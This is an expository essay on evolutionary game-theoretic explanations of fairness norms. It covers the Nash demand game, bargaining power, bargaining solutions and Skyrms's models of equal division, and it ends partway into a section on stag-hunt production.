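# Evolutionary accounts of fairness norms as equilibria of bargaining games

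## Bargaining games, power and evolutionary dynamics

Evolutionary accounts of fairness treat the rules by which people divide things (equal shares, turns, more for whoever did the work) as conventions that spread because they settle disputes easily. A convention is an equilibrium that people follow because they expect one another to follow it, although another equilibrium was possible. The standard example is driving on the left, which British drivers do because they expect everyone else to. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the economist Ken Binmore (2007) argues that fairness norms are also conventions, and that if human ancestors had come to share in some other way, people would now find that way just as solidly founded. The philosopher Brian Skyrms and several later writers have built mathematical models of how such conventions could arise.

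Driving conventions are an imperfect model for fairness norms because hardly anyone cares which side of the road traffic keeps to, whereas people who share a meal or an inheritance care a good deal about who gets the larger part. Binmore gives the example of a honeymooning couple who lose each other in a New York crowd before settling their plans for the evening. He prefers the boxing match and she prefers the ballet, but each would rather be with the other than go alone to their own choice. Either event would work as a convention, but the two of them rank the conventions differently. In such cases the stronger party may tend to get the convention it prefers, and much of the argument about evolved fairness is about whether this happens.

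In this theory, a game is any situation in which what one party gets depends on what another does. The players' plans of action are their strategies, and their payoffs are numbers for how much they want each outcome. Payoffs are measured in utility, a scale that economists construct from the choices a person would make, including choices between gambles. Players need not be selfish, since a woman who wants her neighbour fed can have that among her payoffs. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so if Adam gets 10 and Eve gets 5, these numbers alone do not show that Adam is better off. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others.

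### Demands and ultimatums

Most of this literature uses the Nash demand game, which comes from the mathematician John Nash. Two players each demand a share of a resource. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what they demanded; otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, lists real cases that modellers have used the game for, including trade agreements, sharecropping contracts and the division of housework.

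Suppose two players, whom Binmore calls Adam and Eve, are dividing one unit of a resource, with disagreement payoffs of zero. If Adam demands 0.7 and Eve demands 0.3, neither can gain by changing their demand alone. A player who asks for more gets nothing, because the demands now exceed the resource, and a player who asks for less gets less. The pair of demands is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to any demands x and 1 − x, so every exact division of the resource is an equilibrium, from an even split to one that leaves Eve almost nothing. (If the disagreement payoffs are above zero, this holds for every division that gives each player at least that much.) There are also wasteful equilibria. If both players demand everything, both get nothing, and neither can do better by changing their demand alone.

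Rationality alone does not determine which of these divisions the players will reach. Adam's best demand is one minus whatever he expects Eve to demand, and Eve's best demand is one minus whatever she expects from him. If both expect the same 0.7 to 0.3 split, each does best by demanding the expected share, so the expectation proves correct. The same is true of an even split. Knowing that the other player is rational does not settle the matter, because a rational player would go along with either split if they expected it. Requiring efficiency, meaning that no change could benefit one player without hurting the other, does not narrow the options either, because every exact division is efficient. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

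Nash had an answer of a kind, which Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, sets out and defends. Suppose the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, and let p(x, y) be the probability that demands x and y can both be met. Adam now chooses x to maximise x·p(x, y), and Eve chooses y to maximise y·p(x, y). Writing pₓ and pᵧ for the rates at which p changes with each demand, their best replies satisfy

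x·pₓ + p = 0 and y·pᵧ + p = 0.

Together these imply x·pₓ = y·pᵧ, which is the condition for maximizing the product xy along a line of equal probability. As the uncertainty shrinks, that line approaches the true limit of what is available, and the equilibrium approaches the division with the largest product, in this case an even split. Binmore defends introducing uncertainty on the grounds that nothing in life is ever quite certain. This is reasonable, but the result assumes that both players attach the same probabilities to every pair of demands. It also covers only equilibria in which agreement has some chance, so it doesn't rule out those in which both players demand far too much to agree.

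In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. This change in timing matters a great deal because, if Adam proposes and Eve cares only about her own share, she does better by accepting any positive amount than by refusing it. Adam can foresee this and offer her as little as possible. *Fairness and commitment* (2014) describes the proposer as having, or appearing to have, all the bargaining power.

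The ultimatum game has a Nash equilibrium for every division. If Eve, the responder, is set on refusing anything below a half, the best reply for Adam, the proposer, is to offer a half, and she loses nothing by her policy when he does. The usual objection is that Eve's threat is not credible, because she would lose by carrying it out if Adam actually offered a tenth. Game theorists therefore often require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies remain best replies from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. Under this requirement, Adam takes nearly everything. Experiments are needed to find out how far real people behave like this, and whether a reputation for refusing low offers can make the threat worth carrying out.

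### Repeated play and the folk theorem

People who deal with one another usually expect to do so again, and repetition makes many more agreements possible. Binmore illustrates this with the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each player chooses "dove" or "hawk". Two doves get 2 each and two hawks get 1 each. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 0. In a single round, hawk is the better choice whatever the other player does, so both players choose it and get 1.

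Suppose the game is repeated indefinitely and both players follow this rule: play dove until someone plays hawk, then play hawk forever. A player who keeps to the rule gets 2 every round, while one who breaks it gets 3 once and 1 in each round after that. If a payoff one round from now is worth δ times a payoff today, keeping to the rule is worth 2/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to it is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more, so players who are that patient can cooperate without police, courts or affection for each other.

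The folk theorem, so called because several game theorists arrived at it independently in the early 1950s, generalises the point. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when he or she replies as well as possible. Every feasible pattern of average payoffs that gives each player at least this much is an equilibrium outcome of the indefinitely repeated game, provided that the players are patient enough, expect to go on meeting with no known last round, and can observe one another's conduct well enough to notice a breach. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* gives a version for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the players would also have reason to carry out the punishments.

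Suppose each member of the honeymoon couple gets 2 from their own preferred evening, 1 from the other's and 0 from an evening apart. The theorem then allows them to alternate between boxing and ballet, which gives each an average of 1.5, to choose boxing three nights in four, which gives him 1.75 and her 1.25, or to choose boxing every night. Repetition therefore explains how self-interested people can cooperate, but it also enlarges the demand game's problem of choosing among equilibria. Ślepowroński writes in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* that the interesting question becomes which kind of cooperation people will settle on.

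Differences in power can affect which outcomes are equilibria, because players' minimax payoffs need not be equal. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* compares two versions of a game between a stronger and a weaker type of player. In one version, both types could guarantee themselves €0.10 a round. In the other, weaker players could be replaced and become inactive, which reduced the amount they could guarantee to zero. Both versions have even-handed equilibria, but the second also has equilibria in which the weaker player does worse than in any equilibrium of the first.

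There are two objections to relying on the theorem. *The Game of Life* observes that the original results require repetition with no finite bound, an assumption that is mathematically convenient but hard to justify for mortal creatures. In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, Herbert Gintis argues that the equilibria it describes lack dynamic stability when there are several players. The theorem shows that these equilibria exist, but does little to show whether a population could reach one or stay there after a disturbance. Gintis's objection is the more serious one for an evolutionary theory. It does not remove the selection problem, though, because the demand game has a range of equilibria even when people play it only once.

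### Evolution as imitation

An evolutionary model replaces reasoning with history. It starts with a population in which different people use different strategies, lets them play, and tracks which strategies become more common. The usual tool is the replicator dynamics, a model in which a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. If xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, fᵢ the average payoff to that strategy and f̄ the average payoff across everyone, then

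dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

In the biological reading, payoffs are numbers of offspring, but the cultural reading, in which people copy those who are doing well, matters more for fairness norms. The equation can be derived from this copying. Suppose that each person occasionally compares payoffs with someone picked at random, and that whoever did worse switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. The net flow from strategy j to strategy i is then proportional to xᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ), and summing over all j gives the right-hand side of the equation. This process doesn't require anyone to calculate an equilibrium or know that there is a game.

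A simplified demand game that O'Connor uses shows how this works. The resource is worth 10, and people may demand 3, 5 or 7. A person who demands 3 always gets it. Demanding 5 succeeds unless the other person demands 7, and demanding 7 succeeds only against a person who demands 3. If a third of the population starts with each strategy, the average payoffs are 3 for demanding 3, 3.33 for demanding 5 and 2.33 for demanding 7, against an overall average of 2.89. People who demand 7 become rarer, which makes demanding 5 safer, and the population moves towards everyone demanding half.

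If the population instead starts with 60 per cent demanding 7, 30 per cent demanding 3 and 10 per cent demanding 5, the middle demand earns only 2 on average at first, because most opponents demand 7, and it dies out. The population settles at three sevenths demanding 3 and four sevenths demanding 7. Both strategies then earn 3 on average, compared with 5 for everyone in the equal state, but nobody can do better by changing only their own demand. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a population evolves to it. Simulations by Skyrms and others estimate the size of the basin for equal division. The size matters because evolution can favour an equilibrium, in the sense of reaching it from more starting states, even when reason alone does not single it out.

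The model's simplifications affect what one can conclude from it. People meet at random, everyone copies from the same pool, and no strategy absent at the start can appear later. A population in which everybody demands 3 will therefore stay that way, although the first person to demand 7 would do very well and attract imitators. Binmore's claim that a process of adjustment towards higher payoffs can stop only at a Nash equilibrium holds when someone occasionally tries a new strategy.

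### What bargaining power consists of

Bargaining power, as the term is used here, is whatever improves a party's terms. That covers several quite different advantages.

The simplest source of bargaining power is a good disagreement payoff, since someone who can live comfortably without a deal has less to lose by holding out. But Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show that it matters what "without a deal" means. In a wage dispute, it could mean what each side lives on during the strike, or what each would get by walking away for good, the worker to another job and the firm to other workers. Their analysis supports using the income during the impasse as the disagreement point. The exit option matters only if it beats what the party would have got anyway. Suppose Adam and Eve are equally patient and would divide one unit in half. If Eve could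 leave for an alternative worth 0.4, she still gets half, because a threat to leave for something worse is not credible. If the alternative is worth 0.6, she gets 0.6 and Adam gets the rest. But if she receives 0.4 for as long as the argument lasts, they split only the remaining 0.6, and she ends up with 0.7.

A party can also gain by worsening the other's disagreement payoff. Nash modelled this by adding an earlier stage to the game, in which each side commits to what it will do if talks fail. These threats together set the disagreement point for the bargaining that follows. O'Connor connects the difference between improving one's own disagreement payoff and worsening the other's with a distinction philosophers draw between power to do things and power over other people. A savings account gives its owner the first kind of power, and a credible threat of violence gives the second. Both affect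 the bargaining solution by moving the disagreement point, which is one reason to be careful about drawing moral conclusions from the solution.

Patience works differently. In a game that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, Adam and Eve take turns to make proposals until one is accepted, and delay costs both of them something. Let a be Adam's share when he is the one proposing and e be Eve's share when she is. Adam need offer Eve only what she would get by refusing and proposing next time, discounted for the wait, so 1 − a = δ_E·e. By the same reasoning 1 − e = δ_A·a. Solving the two equations gives

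a = (1 − δ_E)/(1 − δ_A·δ_E).

When the gap between offers becomes very short, the advantage of going first disappears and Adam's share becomes r_E/(r_A + r_E), where r_A and r_E are the rates at which Adam and Eve discount the future. If Adam discounts at 10 per cent a year and Eve at 5, he gets a third and she gets two thirds. Binmore insists that this does not reflect haggling skill, since both players in the model bargain perfectly. Binmore and colleagues find that patience loses its advantage when the risk of an accident ending the talks outweighs the loss from delay, because the players' bargaining powers then approach equality and the disagreement point moves to what each would get after a breakdown.

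The ability to commit is potentially the strongest advantage. If Adam can bind himself to a demand of 0.9 before Eve speaks, he turns the demand game into an ultimatum game with himself as the proposer. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, Binmore stresses that announcing a commitment is not the same as making one, and that anyone who gives a player this ability in a model must explain what makes the commitment binding. The remaining form of advantage is information. Muthoo (1999), in *Bargaining theory with applications*, covers differences in what the parties know alongside discounting, the risk of breakdown, outside options and commitment devices. In evolutionary models, a longer memory of past bargains can be enough to give a player an advantage.

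### Three bargaining solutions

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement out of those available. The rules that matter most for evolved fairness take as given the feasible payoffs and the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs the parties get if they reach no agreement. Here a and e are the payoffs to Adam and Eve, and d_A and d_E are their disagreement payoffs.

The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement that maximises the product of the gains, (a − d_A)(e − d_E). In the weighted form, each gain is raised to a power that represents the player's bargaining strength. Rubinstein's game leads to this weighted form, with the more patient player receiving the larger exponent. Nash also derived the unweighted solution from four conditions. The agreement should be efficient, treat the players symmetrically if their situations are symmetric, and not depend on the units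 used to measure each player's utility. It should also stay the same if agreements that nobody would have chosen become unavailable.

The proportional solution is the efficient agreement at which the parties' gains are in a fixed ratio, so (a − d_A)/(e − d_E) is constant. Binmore calls it egalitarian even when the ratio is far from one, which can mislead readers who don't know his definition. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *Correction*, credit Ehud Kalai's 1977 work with showing that bargainers will keep their gains in a fixed proportion across situations.

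The weighted utilitarian solution is the feasible agreement that maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, w_A·a + w_E·e. The disagreement point does not appear in this sum and matters only because neither party will accept less than they would get without an agreement.

The proportional and utilitarian rules both require a way to compare Adam's utility with Eve's, as a ratio or a pair of weights, but the Nash solution does not. Binmore concludes from this that the Nash solution is a prediction about what self-interested bargainers will do and has no merit as an ethical ideal. To explain where a society gets the numbers that the other two rules require, he appeals to what he calls social indices, and much of the dispute about his theory concerns where those indices come from.

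### The Meeting Game

An example from Binmore makes the differences easy to see. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places but disagree about which is best. If they fail to agree, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. The first three columns of the table give the game as Ślepowroński reproduces it. The other columns are calculated from these, and the last two show what happens if Adam's disagreement payoff rises to 16.

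| Location | Adam | Eve | Gains over (4, 2) | Product of gains | Sum of payoffs | Gains over (16, 2) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36 | −4, 34 | – | 36 | −16, 34 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 2, 34 | 68 | 42 | −10, 34 | – |
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 12, 32 | 384 | 50 | 0, 32 | 0 |
| 4 | 19 | 32 | 15, 30 | 450 | 51 | 3, 30 | 90 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 18, 28 | 504 | 52 | 6, 28 | 168 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24, 24 | 576 | 54 | 12, 24 | 288 |
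| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30, 20 | 600 | 56 | 18, 20 | 360 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36, 16 | 576 | 58 | 24, 16 | 384 |
| 9 | 44 | 8 | 40, 6 | 240 | 52 | 28, 6 | 168 |
| 10 | 46 | 0 | 42, −2 | – | 46 | 30, −2 | – |

A dash marks a location where one of them would rather not meet at all. With the original disagreement payoffs, the equal-gains rule selects location 6, where each gains 24 over not meeting. The Nash solution is location 7, where the product of their gains is 600, and the unweighted utilitarian sum is highest at location 8, at 58.

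The payoffs show why the utilitarian and Nash solutions differ. Between locations 3 and 8, Eve loses 2 units for every 3 that Adam gains, so the sum of their utilities rises until location 8. The next step would give Adam 4 more units and Eve 10 fewer. The Nash solution is at location 7, where the trade is even in percentage terms. Adam's total gain there is 30 and Eve's is 20, so 3 more units for him and 2 fewer for her are each a change of one tenth.

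*Egalitarian and Utilitarian Social Contracts* (2010) works through the same game under other names and counts each of Eve's units double. The Nash solution stays at location 7, because doubling one player's gains doubles every product. The utilitarian choice jumps to location 3, close to what Eve likes best. The proportional solution moves the other way, because balance now requires Adam to gain twice as many units as Eve. No single location achieves that, so the pair would have to mix, meeting at location 8 five days in seven and at location 7 on the other two. Giving Eve's utility more weight therefore helps her under the utilitarian rule and hurts her under the proportional one.

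In the original units, Adam's bargaining position becomes stronger if he finds something agreeable to do alone, so that not meeting is worth 16 to him instead of 4. The locations and Eve's payoffs stay the same. The Nash solution moves from location 7 to location 8, where Adam gets 40 instead of 34 and Eve gets 18 instead of 22. The equal-gains rule moves from location 6 to location 7, the single location that comes closest to equal gains. A lottery that chose location 7 with probability 4/5 and location 8 with probability 1/5 would give each a gain of exactly 19.2. The utilitarian choice stays at location 8.

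The change helps Adam only if he receives the 16 while he and Eve are failing to agree. If he could get it only by leaving the negotiation for good, the analysis of exit options would apply and the Nash outcome would stay at location 7, where he already gets 34. After the change, the Nash and utilitarian rules both select location 8, but for different reasons, so someone who saw Adam and Eve meet there could not tell which rule they were following. Finding out would require changing the disagreement payoffs and seeing whether the meeting place moved.

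Eve loses 4 units between the two Nash outcomes, although nothing has changed in what she wants or has to offer. If evolved fairness norms shift with power in the same way, then people who call the new arrangement fair are endorsing a shift in power, perhaps without noticing, and an appeal to fairness gives Eve little help when she most needs it. The weaker party can rely on such an appeal only if the norms stay the same when power shifts. Binmore holds that working fairness norms are a way of balancing power and never a substitute for it, which leaves open how closely they track it. The answer also affects what one may infer from the evolutionary explanation. Even if self-interested parties would end up at a particular division, it does not follow that they ought to. Anyone who recommends dividing things by power, or merging the aims of rival agents in proportion to it, needs a further argument.

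## Equal division as an evolved convention

Every exact division of the resource is an equilibrium of the demand game, yet almost everyone who faces a simple version of it chooses equal division. Skyrms tries to explain why in *Evolution of the Social Contract*. In his example, two people each demand a share of a chocolate cake to which neither has any special claim, and a referee eats the cake if their demands add up to more than the whole. Skyrms expects nearly everyone to demand half, and he cites an experiment in which all the subjects split a dollar equally.

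Impartiality alone does not explain the preference for half. Suppose the two people must agree on shares for roles A and B before a coin toss assigns the roles. If they care only about the expected amount of cake, a split of 99 to 1 is as good as an even split, because either gives each of them half the cake on average. Skyrms instead uses the replicator dynamics, interpreted biologically so that cake translates into offspring. The success of a demand depends only on the demands it is matched against, not on who makes it. Skyrms calls this the Darwinian veil of ignorance.

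The veil excludes most populations in which everyone makes the same demand. If everyone demands 60 per cent, everyone gets nothing, and a newcomer who demands 35 per cent does better. If everyone demands 30 per cent, a newcomer who demands slightly more does better. Only demands for half the cake or all of it pass this test. A population that demands all of it is easily disturbed, because a few newcomers who demand 45 per cent will sometimes meet each other and get something, while everyone else gets nothing. Demanding half is therefore the only evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that if a whole population uses it, no small group of newcomers with another strategy can do as well. But Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, point out that a population need not settle on a single strategy.

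### The three-demand game

Skyrms's main example allows three demands. Modest players ask for 1/3 of the cake, fair players for 1/2 and greedy players for 2/3. If m, f and g are the shares of the three types in the population, their average payoffs are

modest: 1/3

fair: (1 − g)/2

greedy: 2m/3.

Fair players do better than modest ones when greedy players make up less than a third of the population. Greedy players get nothing from fair players or from each other, so they do better than modest ones only when modest players make up more than half of the population.

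In a population that is half modest and half greedy, modest players earn 1/3. Greedy players get 2/3 in half of their meetings and nothing in the rest, so they also average 1/3. A rare fair player gets 1/2 from modest partners and nothing from greedy ones, averaging 1/4, so the fair strategy dies out. The population also tends to return to an even split between modest and greedy players. If the greedy share rises to 60 per cent, greedy players earn about 0.27 and become rarer, and if it falls to 40 per cent, they earn 0.4 and become more common.

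Biologists call a lasting mixture of types a polymorphism. This one is a trap of the same kind as the mixture of 3s and 7s in O'Connor's game. On average, players waste a third of the cake, because in a quarter of meetings two greedy players lose all of it, and in another quarter two modest players leave a third of it unclaimed.

In one other state, half the population is modest, a third is greedy and a sixth is fair, and all three types earn 1/3. This state is unstable, and a small disturbance can send the population either to equal division or into the trap.

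Dividing the cake more finely creates more traps. Any demand a below one half can coexist with the complementary demand 1 − a when a fraction a/(1 − a) of the population makes the lower demand. Everyone then earns a on average, while a newcomer who demands half earns a/[2(1 − a)], which is always less than a. If the players are dividing ten dimes, two thirds of them can demand four and one third can demand six. They average four dimes each, and a newcomer who demands five averages 3.33. Traps closer to equal division waste less of the cake.

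### How often equal division wins

The case for equal division therefore depends on the sizes of the basins of attraction. Wagner (2012), in *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation*, ran the replicator dynamics from 50,000 random starting points in the three-demand game and found that about 71.7 per cent led to equal division. Alexander and Skyrms ran the process 100,000 times for ten dimes, and 62,209 runs ended with everyone demanding five. Another 27,469 ended in the mixture of fours and sixes. When they varied the number of coins, between 57 and 63 per cent of runs ended in equal division, and the trap nearest to it was always the second most common outcome.

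These percentages are shares of the possible starting states. They are probabilities only if every starting state was equally likely, and there is no evidence about what early human populations demanded. Even if all starting states were equally likely, the explanation is weak. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, ask whether showing that a near-universal habit was more likely than not is enough to explain it. Alexander and Skyrms themselves think the evolutionary explanation falls somewhat short here.

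In theory, a small amount of random experimentation makes equal division more likely. The economist Peyton Young proved that if people occasionally try a demand at random, the population will eventually escape from every trap, and that as experiments become rarer, the share of time it spends at equal division approaches one. But escape can take a very long time. In a population of 10,000 in the four-six trap, about 3,333 people demand six and the rest demand four. Demanding five yields more than demanding four only if fewer than a fifth of the population demand six, so 1,334 of the people demanding six would have to switch to five at the same time. If one person in a hundred experimented in each round and chose among the eleven possible demands at random, about three would switch from six to five. Alexander and Skyrms are right not to base the explanation on this result.

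### When like meets like

Skyrms's own solution drops the assumption that people meet at random. Relatives, for instance, often deal with one another and often behave alike. Skyrms calls the tendency of similar players to meet "positive correlation". It helps fair players because they do better against each other than modest or greedy players do against their own type. Two fair players get 1/2 each, two modest players get 1/3 each, and two greedy players get nothing.

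Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, measures correlation with a number e. A player meets someone of the same type with probability e, and otherwise meets a random member of the whole population. A player whose type has population share x therefore meets the same type with probability x + e(1 − x), and another type with share y with probability (1 − e)y.

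Correlation changes the trap as well as the prospects of fair players. Modest players still earn 1/3, but greedy players now waste more of their meetings on each other and earn 2(1 − e)m/3. For the two to earn the same, the modest share must rise to

m = 1/[2(1 − e)].

A rare fair player in this mixture meets another fair player with probability e and a modest one with probability (1 − e)m, which is exactly 1/2. The fair player's average payoff is therefore

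½(e + ½) = 1/4 + e/2.

This is more than 1/3 when e is greater than 1/6, so fair players can spread from very small numbers only if more than one in six of their meetings are with each other.

Skyrms uses e = 1/5, slightly above this threshold. Modest players then make up 5/8 of the mixture, and a fair newcomer earns 7/20, which is 7/20 − 1/3 = 1/60 more than everyone else. He calculates the same number as the growth rate of a small group of fair players. He also notes that the mixture becomes stable again if correlation falls far enough. The threshold is e = 1/6. Below it, fair players make up (1/6 − e)/(1 − e) of the population in the unstable state with all three types. This fraction shrinks to zero as e rises to 1/6, and the mixture's basin of attraction disappears with it.

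Skyrms proves that when e = 1/5, every population with any fair players evolves to equal division. The proof holds for any process in which strategies spread if they earn more than average and decline if they earn less, so it covers many kinds of learning and imitation as well as the replicator dynamics. If the model is right, this result comes close to explaining why equal division had to evolve, whereas stability against small disturbances would show only how it could have. Without correlation, the corresponding proof covers only populations in which more than 70 per cent are already fair.

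Skyrms therefore still needs a reason to believe that early human interactions were correlated to this degree. He accepts this, and calls his models only "the beginning of an explanation" of the concept of justice.

### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms look for correlation that arises without being built into the model. They place 10,000 players on a 100-by-100 grid, where each interior player has eight neighbours. In every generation, each player bargains with each neighbour over ten dimes, making the same demand every time, and adds up the takings. The player then copies the demand of the most successful neighbour if that neighbour earned more, and otherwise keeps the same demand.

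Equal division took over the whole grid in more than 99.5 per cent of runs. In every run where it failed, fewer than seventeen of the 10,000 players had demanded five at the start. Equal division took over in about sixteen generations on average, while the replicator dynamics took 46 to settle.

In this model, unlike the earlier one, players bargain with neighbours and copy the best performer they can see. To find out which difference mattered, Alexander and Skyrms ran a version in which each player got new random "neighbours" in every generation. The table compares the results.

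| Final state | Replicator dynamics (100,000 runs) | Fixed neighbours (10,000 runs) | Random neighbours (10,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demand 5 | 62,209 | 9,972 | 6,833 |
| Mix of 4 and 6 | 27,469 | 26 | 2,560 |
| Mix of 3 and 7 | 8,801 | 0 | 550 |
| Mix of 2 and 8 | 1,483 | 0 | 54 |
| Mix of 1 and 9 | 38 | 0 | 0 |

The published counts for the grid runs add up to slightly less than 10,000. With random neighbours, the results fell back close to those of the replicator dynamics. Changing the rule so that players copy any more successful neighbour, with a probability that depends on success, made almost no difference. The fixed neighbourhoods therefore account for most of the improvement.

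A block of players who demand five grows into a surrounding region where people demand four or six, because the players outside the block copy those inside it, who earn more. A player just inside the block has eight neighbours who also demand five, and collects 40 dimes. Someone on the border who demands six does best with three neighbours from the block, who give nothing, and five who demand four, for a total of 30 dimes. The player in the block directly opposite collects 35, and anyone who demands four collects at most 32.

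More extreme demands can push the block back briefly. A player on the border who demands nine and has five neighbours who demand one collects 45 dimes, more than anyone nearby, so all the neighbours copy that demand. They then get very little, because those around them also demand nine. Within two more generations, the block regains the lost ground and expands further.

Alexander and Skyrms also started some runs with nobody demanding five, and the grid settled into a mixture of fours and sixes. When they allowed occasional random changes, the first small clump of fives spread until it covered the grid. A few players are enough to start the change on the grid, whereas the well-mixed population needed 1,334 to switch together. Fives are not guaranteed to spread, because the players can be arranged so that everyone who demands five has a more successful neighbour who demands six, but such arrangements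 hardly ever came up by chance.

As Alexander and Skyrms suggest, the grid is probably closer to life in small early communities than random meetings in an infinite population are. But it assumes that people stay in place and can observe how well their neighbours are doing. If they could move away or refuse to deal with someone, the pattern of correlation might change.

### When unlike meets unlike

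D'Arms and colleagues object that correlation can also work against fair players. They reproduced Skyrms's results in their own model, in which members of a finite population pair off until none are left unpaired. They then made players more likely to meet others with different strategies. Under some of these pairing patterns, mixtures of modest and greedy players became fairly robust.

Robustness matters especially here because Skyrms does not describe the psychology behind fair demands or the history that produced them. D'Arms and colleagues explain that such an approach makes up for the missing detail by showing that many different starting points and mechanisms lead to the same result. A plausible change to the model that reverses the result is therefore a more serious problem for Skyrms than for someone with direct evidence about early human societies.

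In *Models and Reality*, Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) offer a reason why people would seek out partners unlike themselves, which is that they choose whom to deal with. Greedy players want modest partners, fair players want fair or modest ones, and modest players do not mind whom they get. Barrett and colleagues suspect that this choice of partners would enlarge the basin of attraction of the modest-greedy mixture.

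A simple case partly supports them. Suppose greedy players are so good at finding modest ones that every modest player ends up with a greedy partner. The mixture then settles with twice as many greedy players as modest ones. Half of the greedy players get 2/3 and the rest get nothing, so both types still average 1/3. A lone fair newcomer finds only greedy partners available and gets nothing, instead of the 1/4 it would average if meetings were random. But two fair newcomers who find each other get 1/2 each, and their strategy spreads. Partner choice can therefore help either side, depending on whether greedy players are better at finding modest players than fair players are at finding each other.

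Skyrms has conceded much of this. He agrees that his correlated model does not hold under arbitrary changes in who meets whom, and says that the model with random meetings already proves the point. In a later lecture, *Evolution and the Social Contract* (2007), he adds that greedy players cannot thrive indefinitely because they will run out of modest partners. He nevertheless accepts that a lasting mixture of greedy and modest players is a real possibility if the pattern of meetings puts fair players at enough of a disadvantage.

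The lecture also gives reasons to doubt that living among neighbours always encourages agreeable behaviour. One strain of *E. coli* makes a poison that kills other strains, but making it slows the strain's own growth. This strain cannot invade in a well-stirred beaker, but a clump of it can take over in a petri dish, where bacteria compete with those next to them. Small groups also produce some negative correlation, because nobody can be their own partner. In a group of N people, this is equivalent to e = −1/(N − 1). For a band of thirty, that is about −0.03, a small handicap compared with the 1/6 that fair players need.

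Some mechanisms favour fairness without relying on family or geography. Skyrms reports that when players can send costless signals before they bargain, greedy types learn to avoid each other and cooperative types learn to find each other. These correlations later fade, but only after greatly enlarging the basin of attraction of equal division. In *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, Alexander answers D'Arms and colleagues with another spatial model and an account of evolutionary explanation meant to avoid their objections about method. These replies weaken the objection by making helpful correlation more plausible, but they do not establish how often early humans met people who bargained as they did.

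### Players who randomise

Barrett and colleagues also point out that Skyrms allows each player only one fixed demand. They add a strategy called Mix, which demands 1/3 half of the time and 2/3 the other half. If everyone plays Mix, the average payoff is 1/3, and a rare fair player earns 1/4. These payoffs match those in the half-modest, half-greedy population, although here all the players are alike. A population of only fair players is stable, and so is one of only Mix players.

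Barrett and colleagues say that fair players will still win if the correlation is strong enough. By the earlier calculation, a rare fair player among Mix players earns 1/2 with probability e and 1/4 otherwise, for an average of 1/4 + e/4. This exceeds 1/3 only if e is greater than 1/3, twice the level needed to break up the mixture of modest and greedy players. At Skyrms's value of 1/5, fair newcomers earn 0.30 and die out. Correlation helps fair players less here because greedy players no longer lose out by meeting one another.

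The importance of this strategy depends on whether people would ever adopt it. Barrett and colleagues cite work showing that in finite populations a single randomising strategy is more robust than a mixture of fixed ones, which is a reason to take it seriously. They leave open whether it is more robust than the fair strategy. Because the randomising strategy is stable, Skyrms's global result holds only for the strategies he considered.

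### What the models explain

Explaining how people came to demand half in a cake game may not explain justice. Barrett and colleagues note that many people think a larger share should go to someone who needs the resource more or who did more to produce it, and that ideas of justice have varied between societies. Skyrms identifies the sense of justice with a disposition to behave in certain ways, so his account implies that modern humans in general have this disposition, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that everyone does.

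They also suggest a different explanation for why people demand half. A player may think, "the other player is just like me, so whatever I do, he'll do too", and if both players must make the same demand, half is the best one. This reasoning confuses correlation with cause, and it isn't specifically ethical. An evolved convention might operate through this habit of thought, or the habit might produce equal division without any such convention. We can't tell which from the fact that people choose half in a laboratory.

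It is also unclear whether human ancestors ever played this game. D'Arms and colleagues point out that nature has no referee who takes the cake when claims conflict. They suggest a looser reading, in which food spoils while people argue or a fight does more harm than the food is worth. On that reading the game may have been fairly common, but the players would usually have known each other, which makes random meetings less realistic and partner choice more realistic. Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, maintains that the bargaining game applies very generally to social exchange and is at least as important as the Prisoners' Dilemma for a theory of the social contract.

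The exact penalty for conflicting claims matters less than these objections might suggest. A milder penalty changes the sizes of the basins of attraction, but both fair division and the trap remain possible. Suppose two players whose demands conflict each keep a sixth of the cake instead of losing everything. A population of fair players is still stable, because a greedy newcomer would get 1/6 instead of 1/2. The trap also survives, with one third of the population modest and two thirds greedy, because everyone in it earns 1/3 while a fair newcomer would earn 5/18.

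How one defends the model against these worries also affects what it explains. If equal division wins because relatives tend to meet, the model is mainly about sharing within families, and equal sharing with strangers needs a further explanation. If it wins because neighbours copy each other, one would expect communities to have reached different norms more often when they were small or newly formed. In *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, Volkov responds to the complaint that such models leave unclear what they explain by proposing to choose one conception of morality before building the model. Barrett and colleagues make the more basic request for evidence that connects the models to real populations, and calculations of basin size cannot provide it.

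### Producing the resource first

The cake in Skyrms's story is a windfall, but people usually have to work together to get something before they can divide it. Wagner adds this stage to the game. Two players first choose whether to hunt stag or hare. A player who hunts hare gets H whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If both hunt stag, they get a resource worth C and play the three-demand game to divide it.

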